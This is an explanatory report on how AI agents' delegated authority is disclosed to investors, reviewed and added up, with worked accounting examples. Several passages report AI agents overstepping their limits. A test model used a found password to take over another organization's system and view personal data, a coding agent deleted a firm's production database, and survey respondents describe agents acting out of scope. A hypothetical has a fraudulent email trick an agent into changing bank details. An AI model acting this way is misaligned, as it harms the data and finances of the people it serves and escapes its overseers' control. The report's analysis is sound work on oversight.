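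Companies also file a shorter form, the 8-K, to announce important events, usually within four business days. Strauss and colleagues collected 7,856 8-K filings that mentioned AI, made by 1,741 companies from November 2022 to September 2025. Almost all of them concerned business ventures, such as licensing agreements and deals for computing power, or financial results. The researchers call this a disclosure gap. The form itself may be partly responsible, since it has an item for major agreements but none for AI failures.

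### What Anthropic tells its future shareholders

Anthropic, which makes the Claude AI models, has written far more about agents than most companies. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on October 26, 2026, includes a prospectus, the document that describes a company to people who might buy its shares. *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that risk factors fill 93 of the prospectus's 335 pages. The risk factors for SpaceX, the rocket and AI company, fill 38 pages.

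*Anthropic IPO filing flags legal risks as Claude advisor offering expands* (Almazora, 2026) reports that Anthropic expects it may face claims for negligence, defective products or failure to warn, including claims over harm from autonomous agents. Courts have not settled whether an AI system is a product or a service, and the amount Anthropic would have to pay may depend on the answer.

An earlier draft went into more detail on agents. Reuters' *Anthropic Says Rogue AI Agents Pose Uncertain Legal Risk For Company* (2026) described software with deep access to customers' systems that can run by itself for days. Anthropic's examples of what such an agent might do wrong included deleting data and making payments that are hard to reverse, according to Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Flags 'Significant & Unpredictable' Legal Risk From Autonomous AI Agents*. Anthropic also warned that the liability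 caps in its contracts might not be "enforceable or adequate", and that it was unclear when an agent's act binds the organization that deployed it.

These warnings concern the risk to a company that sells agents. Investors can learn little from them about the authority that any one customer has delegated. If the distributor's reordering agent ran on Claude, the distributor's exposure would include the agent's $20,000 card and its access to suppliers' bank details. Anthropic might not know the card's limit, and an investor in the distributor would not find it in Anthropic's prospectus.

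However, the liability caps connect the two companies' risks. Suppose the distributor's agent pays $300,000 to a thief, and Anthropic's contract caps its liability at $50,000. If Anthropic is liable and the cap is enforced, the distributor bears at least $250,000 of the loss. If a court refuses to enforce the cap, Anthropic could bear more of it. Shareholders of a company that uses agents therefore have more reason to ask what those agents can do when the company can recover less from its supplier.

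Regulators haven't decided who should pay either. Andrew Ferguson chairs the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer-protection agency. Free Press Journal reports that in September 2026 he suggested that liability would fall on the developers of agents or on the users who instruct them, and asked whether an innocent user should be held responsible for a result nobody foresaw.

Parts of the prospectus concern Anthropic's own delegation. In a passage quoted by Nolan (2026) in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction, the Pentagon*, Anthropic says that its models write "a large and growing share of our code" and do more and more of its research. Anthropic warns that misaligned models, which pursue aims their developers did not intend, could introduce weaknesses into its systems or act outside its controls. Any company that lets agents change its software could write something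 similar. Investors would learn more if the company also said how many of its systems the agents can change without a person's approval.

Anthropic also disclosed a case in which a model's effective authority far exceeded what anyone had meant to give it. Almazora reports that four models reached real computer systems during cyber-security tests because an error had left the test environment connected to the internet. An early version of one model found a stored password and used it to take administrator control of another organization's system. It then collected more credentials, changed settings and viewed one person's personal data. As at PocketOS, a list of the permissions people had granted would not have included this authority.

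Anthropic has long promoted itself as a company that worries about AI, so its candour may partly serve its reputation. It also has a legal reason to be thorough, because shareholders who lose money can sue over a risk that a prospectus left out. Both motives give a company reason to list every possible harm but little reason to measure any of them. Anthropic says that a catastrophic AI incident could exceed what the whole insurance industry could cover. An investor can tell from this that the worst case is very large, but not what to expect from an ordinary agent with a company credit card.

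### When companies exaggerate what their agents do

Companies sometimes have a reason to overstate their agents' authority, because investors like to hear that software has taken over expensive work. The word "agent" is also vague enough to cover almost any software. The law firm Debevoise & Plimpton calls one result "agent washing", after "AI washing", which means exaggerating a company's use of AI.

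Debevoise's *Agent Washing* (2026) uses the term for two opposite mistakes. The first is describing ordinary automation as an agent, or claiming that an agent works alone when people check everything it does. The second is using agents for important work without disclosing the risks, such as poor records of what the agents did or attackers' ability to manipulate them. A company could make both mistakes at once by exaggerating what its agents achieve and not disclosing the harm they could cause.

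Debevoise points out that claims about agents are easier to check than claims about AI in general. It is hard to prove that AI does not "assist with analysis", but if a company says an agent "executes trades", an investor's lawyer can ask how many trades it executed, how many failed and how often a person stepped in. The SEC has already brought cases over exaggerated AI claims, including one in 2025 against Presto Automation, a restaurant-technology company, for misleading statements about its AI product.

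A figure for delegated authority would help here because it would be hard to inflate without consequences. If a retailer told investors that agents "run purchasing" but had to report that they can commit $0 without a person's approval, the claim would look foolish. A retailer that reported $50 million could more credibly say it uses agents seriously, but it would also have to explain how it controls them.

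The threat of lawsuits can also discourage companies from publishing figures. Debevoise advises companies to support their claims about agents with test results and records, and to keep those claims up to date. The advice is sensible, but a cautious lawyer might conclude that it is safest to publish no figure at all. A total that is wrong because someone left out a shared password is easier to attack in court than a statement that agents "may act in unexpected ways".

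Lawyers disagree about whether current securities rules are adequate for AI agents. In an article presented in Davis Polk's *Agentic AI and securities law* (2026), Joe Hall, a partner at the firm, asks whether the rules suit "decision-making systems whose behavior is not fully predictable to those who deploy them". If a company can't fully predict what its agent will do, it will have difficulty telling investors what to expect.

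Eric Juergens, a partner at Debevoise, told Bloomberg Government that a lawyer could easily write a risk factor that fits 95% of companies, but that investors would learn little from it. He recommends that each company write about its own business and the systems it uses, which requires more effort but no new rules.

A company can report an agent's authority without predicting its behaviour, though Hall is right that prediction is a problem. A card with a $20,000 limit allows $20,000 of spending however capable the agent is. The company must know which limits and credentials the agent has, and much of that is in its own records. Hall's concern does apply to agents that find passwords nobody meant to give them, because the list of their powers then depends on what they do.

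### Copying the cyber incident rule

In 2023 the SEC adopted a rule on cybersecurity that Strauss and colleagues want to copy for AI. A public company must file an 8-K within four business days of deciding that a cyber incident is material. It must also explain in its annual 10-K how it manages cyber risks and how its board and executives oversee that work. The rule was still in force in January 2026, according to Bloomberg Government, despite the change of leadership at the SEC.

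Under the proposal, the SEC would add an item for AI incidents to the 8-K and a permanent section on AI to the 10-K. The new section would cover a company's AI strategy, oversight, risks and dependence on outside suppliers. Strauss and colleagues suggest that material incidents should include repeated failures of a model, long outages, errors that force a company to compensate many customers, and the loss of an essential outside model. They would ask only about effects on the business and leave out measures of what a model can do in theory.

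Their proposal would also make it harder for large companies to avoid these rules by staying private. In October 2025, when they wrote, OpenAI and Anthropic were both private and had no duty to file annual reports. Anthropic's planned share sale would bring it under the rules even without the proposal. But many users of agents are still outside the rules, and a small private firm like PocketOS could lose its production database without filing anything with the SEC.

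Strauss and colleagues think the cyber rule has made disclosures faster and easier to compare. However, Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues note that companies wrote more about cyber risks after earlier SEC guidance, but that researchers still disagree about whether the quality of disclosures improved. A similar rule for AI could produce longer reports with little more information.

For delegated authority, the larger weakness is that an incident report comes after the harm. A company whose agent has access to every supplier's bank details would have no incident to report until somebody misused that access, and by then shareholders would already have lost money. The company would also have to report only material incidents, and a single small award like the one against Air Canada would never be material.

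The yearly section would be more useful because it would cover the company's position before anything goes wrong. As Strauss and colleagues describe it, the section would deal mainly with how a company manages its AI, so a company could report that a committee reviews its agents every quarter without saying how much those agents can spend. For investors to get that information, the SEC would have to ask for the total agents can spend, and perhaps require the same breakdown each year so that investors could see changes. Any such rule would also have to keep disclosures from revealing which credentials are worth stealing.

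### Records of who authorized what

Lawmakers and bank regulators have focused on records of individual agents' actions. Senator Mark Warner introduced a U.S. Senate bill on this subject, the *AI AGENT Act of 2026* (S. 5051), on July 21, 2026, the day OpenAI reported that its test agents had hacked into part of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The bill's official purpose is to promote competition and make it cheaper for consumers to switch between online services.

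The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) explains that the bill would let people use an AI agent of their choice on large online platforms, which would have to admit the agent on the same terms as the person. Companies that provide such agents would register with the FTC, which could revoke their registration. The agents would have to follow users' instructions, protect their data and keep real-time records that an auditor could check. In a June press release, the Office of Sen. Warner (2026) adds that an agent would have to make clear to websites that it has valid authorization.

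The Senate referred the bill to its Commerce Committee the day Warner introduced it, and it was still there when Davis Wright Tremaine wrote about it later that month. Even if passed, the bill would leave the main questions about liability open. Davis Wright Tremaine notes that the bill does not settle when an agent can legally bind its user, or who bears the loss when an agent with valid authorization does something nobody approved.

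Luitel (2026), in *Google can track exactly how your agent spends your money*, gives the example of a person who tells an agent to find a shirt for under $30 but not to buy it. The agent orders the shirt anyway. The retailer records the order, the company behind the agent records the instruction, and the payment service records the charge. All three records may be accurate, but nothing in them links the charge to the instruction. Luitel points out that the bill would not expressly require a chain of evidence across companies' systems.

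Luitel would attach to each task a reference number and a signed statement of what the user had allowed. Every company involved would keep the number in its records, and the retailer would check the statement before completing the sale. In the shirt example, the retailer would see that the agent had no permission to buy and refuse the order. If the agent passed the task to another agent, it would have to pass on the same reference number and limit.

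This would also help a company add up authority across its agents, because the signed limits would show which agents share a task. But a record of actions alone leaves out authority that an agent has never used. The bill comes closer to covering unused authority, because it requires an eligible agent's authority to be documented, limited and revocable. However, the bill deals with consumers' agents, so it would probably do little for an investor in the distributor.

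The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has started with agents inside organizations. Luitel reports that NIST asks in a February 2026 draft paper how an agent can prove its authority, how to connect that authority to a person, and how to keep records that others can verify. NIST leaves agents from untrusted outside sources for later. This order would suit the distributor well, since its reordering agent mostly uses the company's own systems.

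Banks face similar questions from their regulators. In 2026 the Financial Stability Board, an international body that coordinates financial regulators, asked for comments on "sound practices" for financial institutions that use AI. One of its questions was whether the practices struck the right balance between the risks of AI in general and the risks of newer kinds of AI, including agents.

JPMorganChase, the largest US bank, replied on July 22, 2026 with *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)*. The paper argues that a bank should not treat an agent as just another service account running fixed instructions, because an agent chooses which tools to use and which systems to enter. The bank would give each agent only the access its task requires and name a person accountable for it. At least for riskier agents, it would also check that each proposed action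 is within the agent's authority before the action takes effect.

JPMorganChase also recommends keeping "delegated-lineage records", which a bank could use to reconstruct who authorized an important action, within what limits, and how the authority changed as one agent passed work to another. With such a record, the distributor's finance team could see that the reordering agent and its sub-agent share one card, and avoid counting it twice.

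JPMorganChase's reply is better evidence of what a large bank thinks it should do than of what banks have done. The bank says that many of these practices are new and that companies do not yet apply them uniformly. It says it is building its own controls for more advanced future agents. It also asks regulators to avoid fixed technical requirements and to let each firm match its controls to its risks. That flexibility is reasonable while the technology changes so quickly, but it would make banks harder for outsiders to compare.

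None of the eight practices in the reply involves adding up the authority of all the bank's agents. A bank could follow all eight and know who authorized each agent without knowing how much the agents could commit together. The lineage records would supply most of what it needs to calculate that total, if they cover authority an agent has never used as well as the actions it has taken.

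## What access reviews record and what surveys find

Access reviews cover every entitlement on an account, used or unused, so many companies already have a record of permissions that nobody has used. The results look like a good starting point for measuring what AI agents can do, but companies developed these reviews for employees, and a reviewer only has to decide whether each account still needs each permission.

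### How a review works

Details vary, but most reviews follow five steps:

1. The IT department extracts a list of accounts and entitlements from each system. Auditors may ask for proof that the list is complete, since nobody can review an account that isn't on it.
2. The department assigns each line to a reviewer. Managers usually review their own staff, and whoever runs a system reviews its service accounts.
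3. The reviewer certifies each entitlement, meaning that the account still needs it, or revokes it.
4. An administrator removes the revoked entitlements, and ideally someone checks that they are gone.
5. The company keeps the list, the decisions, the reviewers' names and the dates as evidence for its auditors.

Companies commonly review access every quarter for powerful accounts and once a year for the rest. Suppose an accounts clerk moves to the sales team. At the next review, the clerk's new manager sees that the clerk can still approve invoices and revokes the permission. This works because the manager knows the clerk and the job. But the reviewer of an AI agent's service account may see only a name like "svc-inventory-02" and a description written for an older program.

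The lists can also be very long. Veza (2025), which sells identity-security software, analyzed millions of identities and found that the average one held about 100,000 permissions, though a few very powerful accounts may raise that average. A reviewer checking one permission a second would need almost 28 hours to get through that many. Partly because the lists are so long, reviewers often approve a role or group, which bundles many permissions, and trust that someone chose its contents well.

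Amy Blackshaw, who runs identity marketing at the security company Palo Alto Networks, argues in The Enterprise AI Show's *Agents Are Identities Too* (2026) that quarterly reviews by people are painful and error-prone. Her employer sells software to replace much of that work, but few reviewers are likely to disagree with her.

### Which rules call for reviews

Section 404 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 requires the managers of US public companies to assess every year whether their controls over financial reporting work. At larger companies, an outside auditor must also give an opinion. The auditor follows AS 2201, a standard from the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which oversees the auditors of public companies. AS 2201 includes access to programs among the general computer controls that matter to an audit. A completed access review is a common way to show that this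 control works, although neither the Act nor the standard explicitly requires one.

Section 404 covers only financial reporting, so it applies to an agent that can edit invoices but might not apply to one that can delete customers' bookings, even if the second could do more damage.

Special Publication 800-53, a catalog of security controls from the US standards agency NIST, is mandatory for federal agencies, and many companies follow it by choice. Control AC-2 requires an organization to review its accounts at intervals it sets. AC-5 covers the separation of duties between people. AC-6 requires "least privilege", which means giving each user only the access that the user's tasks need. AC-6 also applies to processes acting on a user's behalf, which fairly describes AI agents.

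Other companies review access because their customers expect it. ISO 27001 is an international standard for managing information security, and a SOC 2 report is an accountant's examination of a service company's controls. Under both, a company is expected to adjust or remove access as needs change and to keep conflicting duties apart. Jarmolowicz (2026), in *Non-human identities are outnumbering humans. Can your controls keep up?*, notes that ISO 27001 doesn't distinguish between human and machine identities, so a company can't leave agents out because they are software. Jarmolowicz's firm distributes identity-management products, but this reading seems right.

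A company can satisfy all of these rules without ever adding up what its accounts can do.

### The one routine check on combinations

Segregation of duties means dividing a task so that no single person can both commit a fraud and hide it. For example, a clerk who can add suppliers and approve payments could invent a supplier and pay it, so a company gives those permissions to different people. During an access review, software compares each account's permissions with a list of forbidden pairs and flags any account that has both permissions in a pair.

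This check is the best precedent for measuring an agent's combined authority, because other parts of the review treat each permission separately. However, it covers only the combinations that someone thought to list. An account with 300 entitlements has 44,850 possible pairs and more than 4.4 million groups of three. Nobody writes a rule for each, and companies tend to concentrate on known frauds in their finance systems.

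The check also usually looks at one account at a time. Two agents with separate accounts would pass even if one could give the other instructions. Splitting a task between two people helps because the second person may notice something odd and refuse. If two agents run on the same model and rely on the same records, the same trick may fool both, so splitting a task between them probably gives less protection.

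### Four correct approvals

Suppose the distributor's finance team sets up an agent of its own, which pays supplier invoices that match an order and a delivery record. Suppose too that the next access review picks up the reordering agent's mailbox. Four lines on the list concern the two agents:

| Agent | Entitlement | Reviewer | Reason to approve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reordering | Edit supplier records | Purchasing manager | Suppliers move offices and change banks |
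| Reordering | Use the warehouse mailbox | Warehouse manager | Suppliers confirm orders by email |
| Payment | Read supplier records | Finance manager | The agent needs bank details to pay |
| Payment | Pay matched invoices up to $40,000 each | Finance manager | Each payment needs a real order and delivery |

The reviewers are right to approve all four. The segregation-of-duties check also finds no conflict, because neither account can both edit bank details and make payments.

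A thief then emails the warehouse mailbox, pretends to be a supplier and gives a new account number. The reordering agent updates the supplier's record. Over the next month, the payment agent pays five genuine invoices of $36,000 each into the thief's account:

5 × $36,000 = $180,000

The reordering agent has a spending limit of $20,000 a month and has spent none of it. The review omits the $180,000 because that figure depends on which invoices fall due before someone notices the change.

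Thieves have long tricked human clerks in the same way, and the usual defence would work here too. The distributor could hold payments after any change of bank details until an employee has phoned the supplier on a known number. But someone would first have to notice that one agent's edits control where the other agent's payments go, and the review doesn't require anyone to look for that.

### What a completed review leaves out

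An access review doesn't record how much money each permission affects. "Edit supplier records" takes up one line whether the company pays those suppliers $1,000 a month or $10 million, so a reviewer with 400 lines to check can't tell from the list which ones need the most attention.

The list also omits authority that an agent can gain through other accounts. At PocketOS, for example, a coding agent used a stray token to delete the firm's production database.

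Access reviews can also miss agents that are created and deleted between reviews, because each review covers only the accounts that exist on the day the data is extracted. If a company reviews access every 90 days and each agent lasts 10 days, a given agent has a 10 in 90 chance of existing on that day, so the review would miss about eight out of nine agents.

Revoking an agent's access may not stop what it has already started. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (Zhou and Zhang, 2026), a survey of research on limiting agents, describes several ways authority can outlast its approval. A sub-agent can carry on after its parent changes the plan, a message can stay in a queue after someone withdraws permission to send it, and an agent can keep a copy of data it is no longer allowed to read. Removing the entitlement completes the fourth step of the review but doesn't address any of these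 problems.

Finally, an access review produces thousands of separate decisions but no measure of the total access granted. SC Media's *The Invisible Majority* (2026), citing IBM, describes most organizations as unable to say how many unmanaged machine identities they have or what access those identities hold collectively. Counting approved permissions wouldn't be a useful measure, because permission to read the lunch menu would count as much as permission to pay suppliers.

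Many companies don't regularly review machine accounts. The security company Sophos surveyed 5,000 organizations in 17 countries for *The State of Identity Security 2026* (2026) and found that only 34% regularly rotated or audited their service accounts and other non-human identities. The share that reviews permissions may be lower, because rotating a credential means replacing it with a new one, without checking what its holder can do.

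Companies can also leave agents out of the stricter reviews they give to "privileged" accounts. For Palo Alto Networks' *2026 Identity Security Landscape* (2026), a research firm asked 2,930 cybersecurity decision-makers in March and April 2026 which definition of a privileged identity best matched their organization's. Only 15% chose the one that covers any machine identity with access to sensitive data, while 39% chose the one limited to top-level IT administrators.

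### Registering agents by name

Identity systems have started to give agents their own entries. Microsoft Entra, which organizations use to manage logins and permissions, now does this through Entra Agent ID. According to Microsoft's *Assign Sponsors and Owners to Agent Identities*, anyone who creates an agent identity must name a sponsor, a human user accountable for the agent's access and for how long it stays in use.

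Microsoft assigns business and technical responsibility for an agent to separate roles. An owner looks after the agent's setup and credentials. A sponsor represents the business and takes part in access reviews, but has no technical control over the agent. A manager can request further access for the agent.

The distributor's reordering agent currently shares a service account, so no list shows the agent separately. An agent identity would give it a name, its own permissions and a contact person for questions. It would also let an investigator filter the sign-in logs to show only agents.

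A named sponsor may still know little about the agent's authority. The software firm Simform notes that Entra makes the agent's creator its sponsor by default. The warehouse employee who set up the reordering agent knows a lot about stock but may not know that write access to supplier records includes bank details. Simform adds that in Copilot Studio, Microsoft's tool for building agents, no role is responsible by default for deleting abandoned agents.

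Sponsors also leave the organization. *Control 2.26*, a guideline for financial firms that use Entra, compares an agent whose sponsor has left to an insider threat, because nobody is watching it or approving its access. Microsoft's *Manage agent identities in your organization* describes how sponsorship transfers automatically when a sponsor leaves. The transfer keeps the sponsor field filled in, but the new sponsor may never have heard of the agent.

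Organizations could have too many agents for personal sponsorship to work. Microsoft tells customers to expect thousands or even millions of agents, concludes that "manual oversight isn't possible", and recommends automated rules instead. If Microsoft is right, many sponsors will be responsible for agents whose permissions they have never read.

According to Microsoft, the activity logs for Graph, the interface through which software reaches Microsoft's services, don't separate agents from other identities. They record an agent's requests under either an application or a user, so an investigator has to match them with the sign-in logs to find out which requests came from agents.

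A registry also covers only the agents that someone registers. It would not include the physician's agent from the telemedicine example, which used the physician's own login. *AI Agents at Work 2026* (2026), from Okta, another identity company, suggests that every organization should be able to say where its agents are, what they can connect to and what they can do. An organization can use a registry to answer the first question well and the other two in part, but the registry doesn't show how much the agents can do together.

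### What companies say about their agents

The security company Illumio surveyed 1,100 IT and security decision-makers in ten countries. *AI agent permissions are outrunning security* (Zorz, 2026) reported the results in October 2026. Seventy percent said that AI in their organization now decides or does things that a person would have had to approve a year earlier.

The 70% is a share of organizations, but readers can easily mistake it for a share of actions. A company counts toward it whether it has delegated one minor decision or hundreds of important ones. If 70 out of 100 companies had each stopped approving 1% of their agents' actions, the survey result could still be 70%.

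In Illumio's survey, 84% of respondents said they had visibility into how AI systems reach data and other systems, but only 49% said they could see and audit every action an agent takes. The same people answered both questions, so the gap can't come from differences between samples. Without a full record of actions, an organization will struggle to tell which of its agents' permissions are in use and which it could safely remove.

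Lagonsin (2026), in *Illumio warns AI authority is outpacing security controls*, reports that 26% of respondents were comfortable letting AI grant or revoke access permissions without supervision, though this doesn't mean they had done so. An agent with that power could expand its own authority or another agent's, so a list of its current permissions would be a poor guide to what it could do later. About a quarter of respondents said AI had already reached data it should not have, and a similar share said it had taken or triggered an unauthorized action.

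Only a quarter of respondents named an explicit definition of permitted actions as one of their two main controls, the lowest share for any option. Without such a definition, a company can't tell whether an agent has more effective authority than anyone meant to give it.

Other surveys from 2026 broadly agree but differ in detail. *87% say their AI controls need to work better* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that over half of 3,600 decision-makers said their AI could act on its own. A month earlier, *Companies want autonomous IT operations but hesitate to let AI act alone* (Pogorelec, 2026) reported that 77% of companies were reluctant to let AI act without human approval. These findings can both be true, since companies often adopt practices they have reservations about.

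Cybersecurity Insiders' *2026 AI Risk and Readiness Report* (2026) found that 53% of 1,253 respondents had agents with write access to collaboration tools. *65% of Enterprises Have Seen AI Agents Act Out of Scope* (Mascellino, 2026) describes a survey by the research firm EMA in which 65% of enterprises had seen agents go beyond their intended scope. In research by EMA and the security company Cequence, 94% of IT and security leaders trusted that their agents didn't have excessive permissions, but only a third of organizations enforced this.

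Scheduled reviews seem to play a small part in catching agents' out-of-scope actions. SecureWorld's *Enterprises Say Their AI Agents Are Secure; the Data Say Otherwise* reports that 8% of organizations would discover such an action only at a scheduled review, and that 46% could not easily produce a complete record of one agent's activity over the past 30 days.

### Counting machine identities

Several companies have tried to count how many machine identities exist for each human one. A machine identity is an account or credential that belongs to software or a device. CyberArk surveyed 2,600 security decision-makers for *Identity Security in 2025* (2025), and Palo Alto Networks, which has since bought CyberArk, used the same research firm for a larger survey in 2026. *What 27 Million NHIs Taught Us About Identity Sprawl, Secret Exposure* (Cabra, 2025) reports a direct count by the security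 company Entro, based on 27 million identities in real systems. Rubrik Zero Labs' *Identity Is a Major Risk. And It's Going to Get Worse* (2025) and an earlier report from Veza also give ratios.

| Source | Date | Machine identities per human |
|---|---|---|
| Veza | May 2024 | 17 |
| Rubrik Zero Labs | March 2025 | 45 |
| CyberArk | 2025 | 82 |
| Cabra | First half of 2025 | 144 |
| Palo Alto Networks | March–April 2026 | 109 |

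Growth explains some of the range, but the figures from 2025 alone differ by a factor of three. The companies probably count different things. An application with one account, two certificates and five access tokens could count as one machine identity or eight.

The Palo Alto Networks figure of 109 machine identities per human includes 79 AI agents, which leaves 30 of every other kind. A year earlier, CyberArk put the total at 82. Unless well over half of those 82 were already agents, the number of ordinary service accounts, certificates and tokens per person must have fallen sharply. A drop like that is hard to believe when respondents expected machine identities to grow by 77% over the next year. They may have begun to call older programs agents, or they may have been guessing.

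At 79 agents per person, a company with 500 employees would have 39,500 agents. Yet in a survey by the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group, 58% of organizations estimated that they had between one and 100 agents in total, according to CIO Influence. The definition of an agent almost certainly differs between the two surveys.

A reliable count would still be a poor measure of authority, because one identity with administrator privileges could do more harm than a thousand that can each read a single log file. Cabra reports that 5.5% of the machine identities in Amazon's cloud service had administrator privileges. Cabra thinks the share is higher elsewhere, because Entro's customers already take the problem seriously. It could instead be lower, if companies tend to hire Entro after finding a problem.

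### How far to trust vendor surveys

Almost all of these surveys come from companies that sell products to address the problems the surveys report. Illumio sells tools that restrict which systems can reach one another, and 69% of its respondents agreed that limiting what AI can access matters more than predicting every threat. People tend to agree with statements like that when asked whether they agree or disagree. Illumio also reported that only 27% of respondents said advanced AI had made its kind of product more important. Publishing this less favorable result makes the survey somewhat more credible.

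The main weakness is who takes part, rather than the sample size. A random sample of 1,100 would usually come within about three percentage points of the truth, but market researchers can't pick companies at random and make them answer. A larger sample doesn't help if the people who agree to take part are unusual.

Survey results also depend on who answers. In the Palo Alto Networks survey, 86% of respondents were executives or senior managers, and only 1.4%, about 41 people, were senior individual staff. The company reports that 54% of executives thought their organization was completely effective at enforcing least privilege, while 61% of "the practitioners doing the work" disagreed. But many of those practitioners must have been managers themselves. In the same survey, 91% of respondents believed they could rapidly contain a compromised agent, although fewer than half had core controls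 such as a way to revoke an agent's credentials.

Small changes in survey wording can produce very different results. Illumio found that 84% of respondents reported visibility into their AI systems' access. In a Rubrik survey of more than 1,600 people, covered in Security MEA's *Agentic AI Surge Exposes Growing Security Gaps*, 23% reported full visibility of their agents, and Rubrik thought even that figure was probably too high. Respondents have some reason to exaggerate, since admitting they can't see their own agents reflects badly on them.

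The surveys are therefore decent evidence that many companies have given agents real authority they can't fully track, but poor evidence of how many companies have done so or how much authority they have given. A better study would pick agents at random, have a specialist work out everything each one could do, and compare the results with the company's own records. That would be slow and expensive, and few companies would volunteer.

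### What agents did in a million actions

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) avoids the problem of self-reporting by examining what agents did. Anthropic sampled 998,481 tool calls made through the interface that other companies use to build on its Claude models. A tool call is a single use of a tool by an AI system, such as running code or sending a message. Claude classified each call from its context.

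Eighty percent of the calls came from agents that appeared to have at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions or a requirement for human approval. A human appeared to be involved in some way in 73% of the calls. Only 0.8% of the actions appeared to be irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer.

These figures are more reassuring than the surveys, but the 73% is an upper bound. When Anthropic's staff checked Claude's classifications by hand, the labels of no human involvement were nearly always correct, but some calls labeled as having human involvement had none. Human involvement also fell from 87% of calls on the simplest tasks to 67% on complex ones.

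The 0.8% is still about 8,000 calls in the sample. At that rate, an agent that makes 1,000 calls a day would take eight irreversible actions a day.

Reversibility is also hard to judge from a single call. In the distributor's case, the reordering agent's edit to the supplier's bank details would probably count as reversible, since anyone could change the number back. But the loss comes later, when another agent makes the payments.

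Anthropic also studied Claude Code, its coding agent, for which it can follow whole sessions. New users let it run without approving each action in about 20% of sessions, while users with around 750 sessions of experience did so in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving each step to watching and stepping in. That is plausible for software, where people can test the result before they use it, but mistakes in payments are harder to correct.

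Switching to automatic approval lets an agent do more on its own without adding any entitlements. An access reviewer could therefore find this quarter's entitlement list identical to the last one and miss that the user had stopped checking the agent's work.

Anthropic acknowledges the study's limits. The data cover one company's models in late 2025 and early 2026, and nearly half the calls involved software engineering. Anthropic couldn't distinguish real actions from tests. Sampling by call also gives more weight to busy agents, so an agent that edits 500 files counts 500 times as much as one that makes a single $50,000 payment.

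An access review lists an agent's permissions but doesn't show which ones the agent uses. Anthropic's study has the opposite weakness as a measure of delegated authority, because its data show agents' actions but not the permissions behind them. An agent with full administrator rights that had only ever read calendars would look harmless in the sample.

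## How to add up authority without counting it twice

A company with a complete list of its agents' limits and permissions would still have to turn it into a total. Simply adding up the limits gives too high a figure if several of them draw on the same money, and an obvious correction can make the figure too low.

### One card account and four agents

Suppose a company has a card account on which it can owe at most $100,000, and it pays the bill at the end of each month. Four AI agents use the account. A lead agent may spend $50,000 a month, and its two sub-agents may spend $30,000 a month each. A separate agent, which works for another team, may spend $40,000 a month. The gross authority is:

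$50,000 + $30,000 + $30,000 + $40,000 = $150,000

The account can't pay out that much. The maximum exposure for the month depends on how the sub-agents' limits work.

If the sub-agents draw on the lead agent's balance, every purchase by a sub-agent leaves the lead agent with less. The three agents can then spend at most $50,000 between them, and the separate agent can spend another $40,000, so the maximum exposure is $90,000.

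If the payment software checks each purchase only against the limit of the agent making it, their limits would let the lead agent and its sub-agents spend $110,000 between them. The separate agent would bring the total to $150,000, but the account limit caps the maximum exposure at $100,000.

The same calculation gives both answers, working upward from the agents. At each shared balance, it adds up what the agents drawing on that balance could spend and carries the lower of that sum and the balance's own limit up to the next level. With a shared balance, the lead agent's group adds $50,000 to the account's total instead of $110,000. With separate checks, nothing reduces the sum until it reaches the account.

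A finance team could report too much or too little. A total of $150,000 would include money that the account can't pay out. To avoid double counting, the team might leave out every sub-agent, much as group accounts under IFRS 10 leave out internal loans. It would then report $90,000, which is correct if the sub-agents draw on the lead agent's balance but $10,000 too low if they don't. The account limit keeps this error small. If the company raised that limit to $200,000, agents with separate checks could spend $150,000, and the team would still report $90,000.

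The list of four limits looks the same in both arrangements. Labelling each limit with the balance it draws on would distinguish the two, but someone may also have to test the labels, because a policy can describe a shared balance that the payment software doesn't enforce.

### Three agents with one database credential

Suppose three of the four agents also use the same credential to read a database of 200,000 customer records. The data at risk is 200,000 records, not 600,000, because a thief who has copied the database through one agent gains nothing by copying it again through another.

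There are still three ways to lose it. If each agent has a 2% chance of being taken over in a given year, and the three chances are independent, the chance that a thief gets in through at least one of them is:

1 − 0.98³ ≈ 5.9%

Agents that run on the same model may not fail independently, because the same trick may fool all of them. In the extreme case where they always fail together, the chance of a failure is only 2%, but each failure means the company loses control of three agents at once.

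So the company should count the 200,000 records once and list the number of agents that can reach them beside that count. Removing one agent's access makes a loss less likely but leaves 200,000 records at risk, while deleting old records makes a loss smaller but no less likely. A single total would not show this difference, nor would a list that puts the credential under only one of the three agents.

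### Why every limit needs a period

The $90,000 and $100,000 figures apply to a single month with the bill paid at the end. Paying more often can raise the exposure without changing any limit. The account limit caps what the company owes at one time, so if it pays every week, the agents can use the $100,000 again in the second week. Agents with separate checks could then spend their full $150,000 in the month.

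Adding limits that cover different periods causes a similar error. If the separate agent's $40,000 limit were weekly, it would allow $160,000 over four weeks, so the $40,000 could not be added directly to the lead agent's monthly $50,000. The account limit would then cap total spending even with a shared balance, making the maximum exposure for the month $100,000 instead of $90,000.

When limits reset also matters. A thief who took over all the agents on the evening of January 31 could spend $90,000 that night and, if the company paid its bill at midnight, another $90,000 in the morning. The total would be $180,000 in two days under a monthly limit of $90,000. A limit on spending over any 30-day period would prevent this.

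Some limits have no period. The distributor's payment agent, for example, could pay matched invoices of up to $40,000 each, but nothing capped the number of invoices. A record should show "no total limit" for that agent, because the $40,000 limit applies only to each payment.

The most useful period for adding up an agent's spending authority is probably the time the company would need to notice a problem and cut off the agent. If that would take three days, a daily limit of $5,000 would cap the loss at $15,000. A monthly limit would do little to reduce the three-day total, since the agent could spend the month's allowance in an hour.

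### Why separate checks can't protect a shared budget

In the card example, the lead agent's $50,000 balance protects the company only if the software enforces it across all three agents. *Global Coherence* (Heng, 2026) proves that agents checking only their own spending can't enforce a shared balance on their own.

In Heng's example, two agents share a budget of 10, and neither has spent anything yet. One agent checks that 6 is less than 10 and spends 6. The other can't see that spending, so it does the same. Both checks are correct, but together the agents have spent 12. The same can happen with any budget of at least one unit and any team of two or more agents. For example, two sub-agents could each see the lead agent's $50,000 balance and make a $30,000 purchase, for a total of $60,000.

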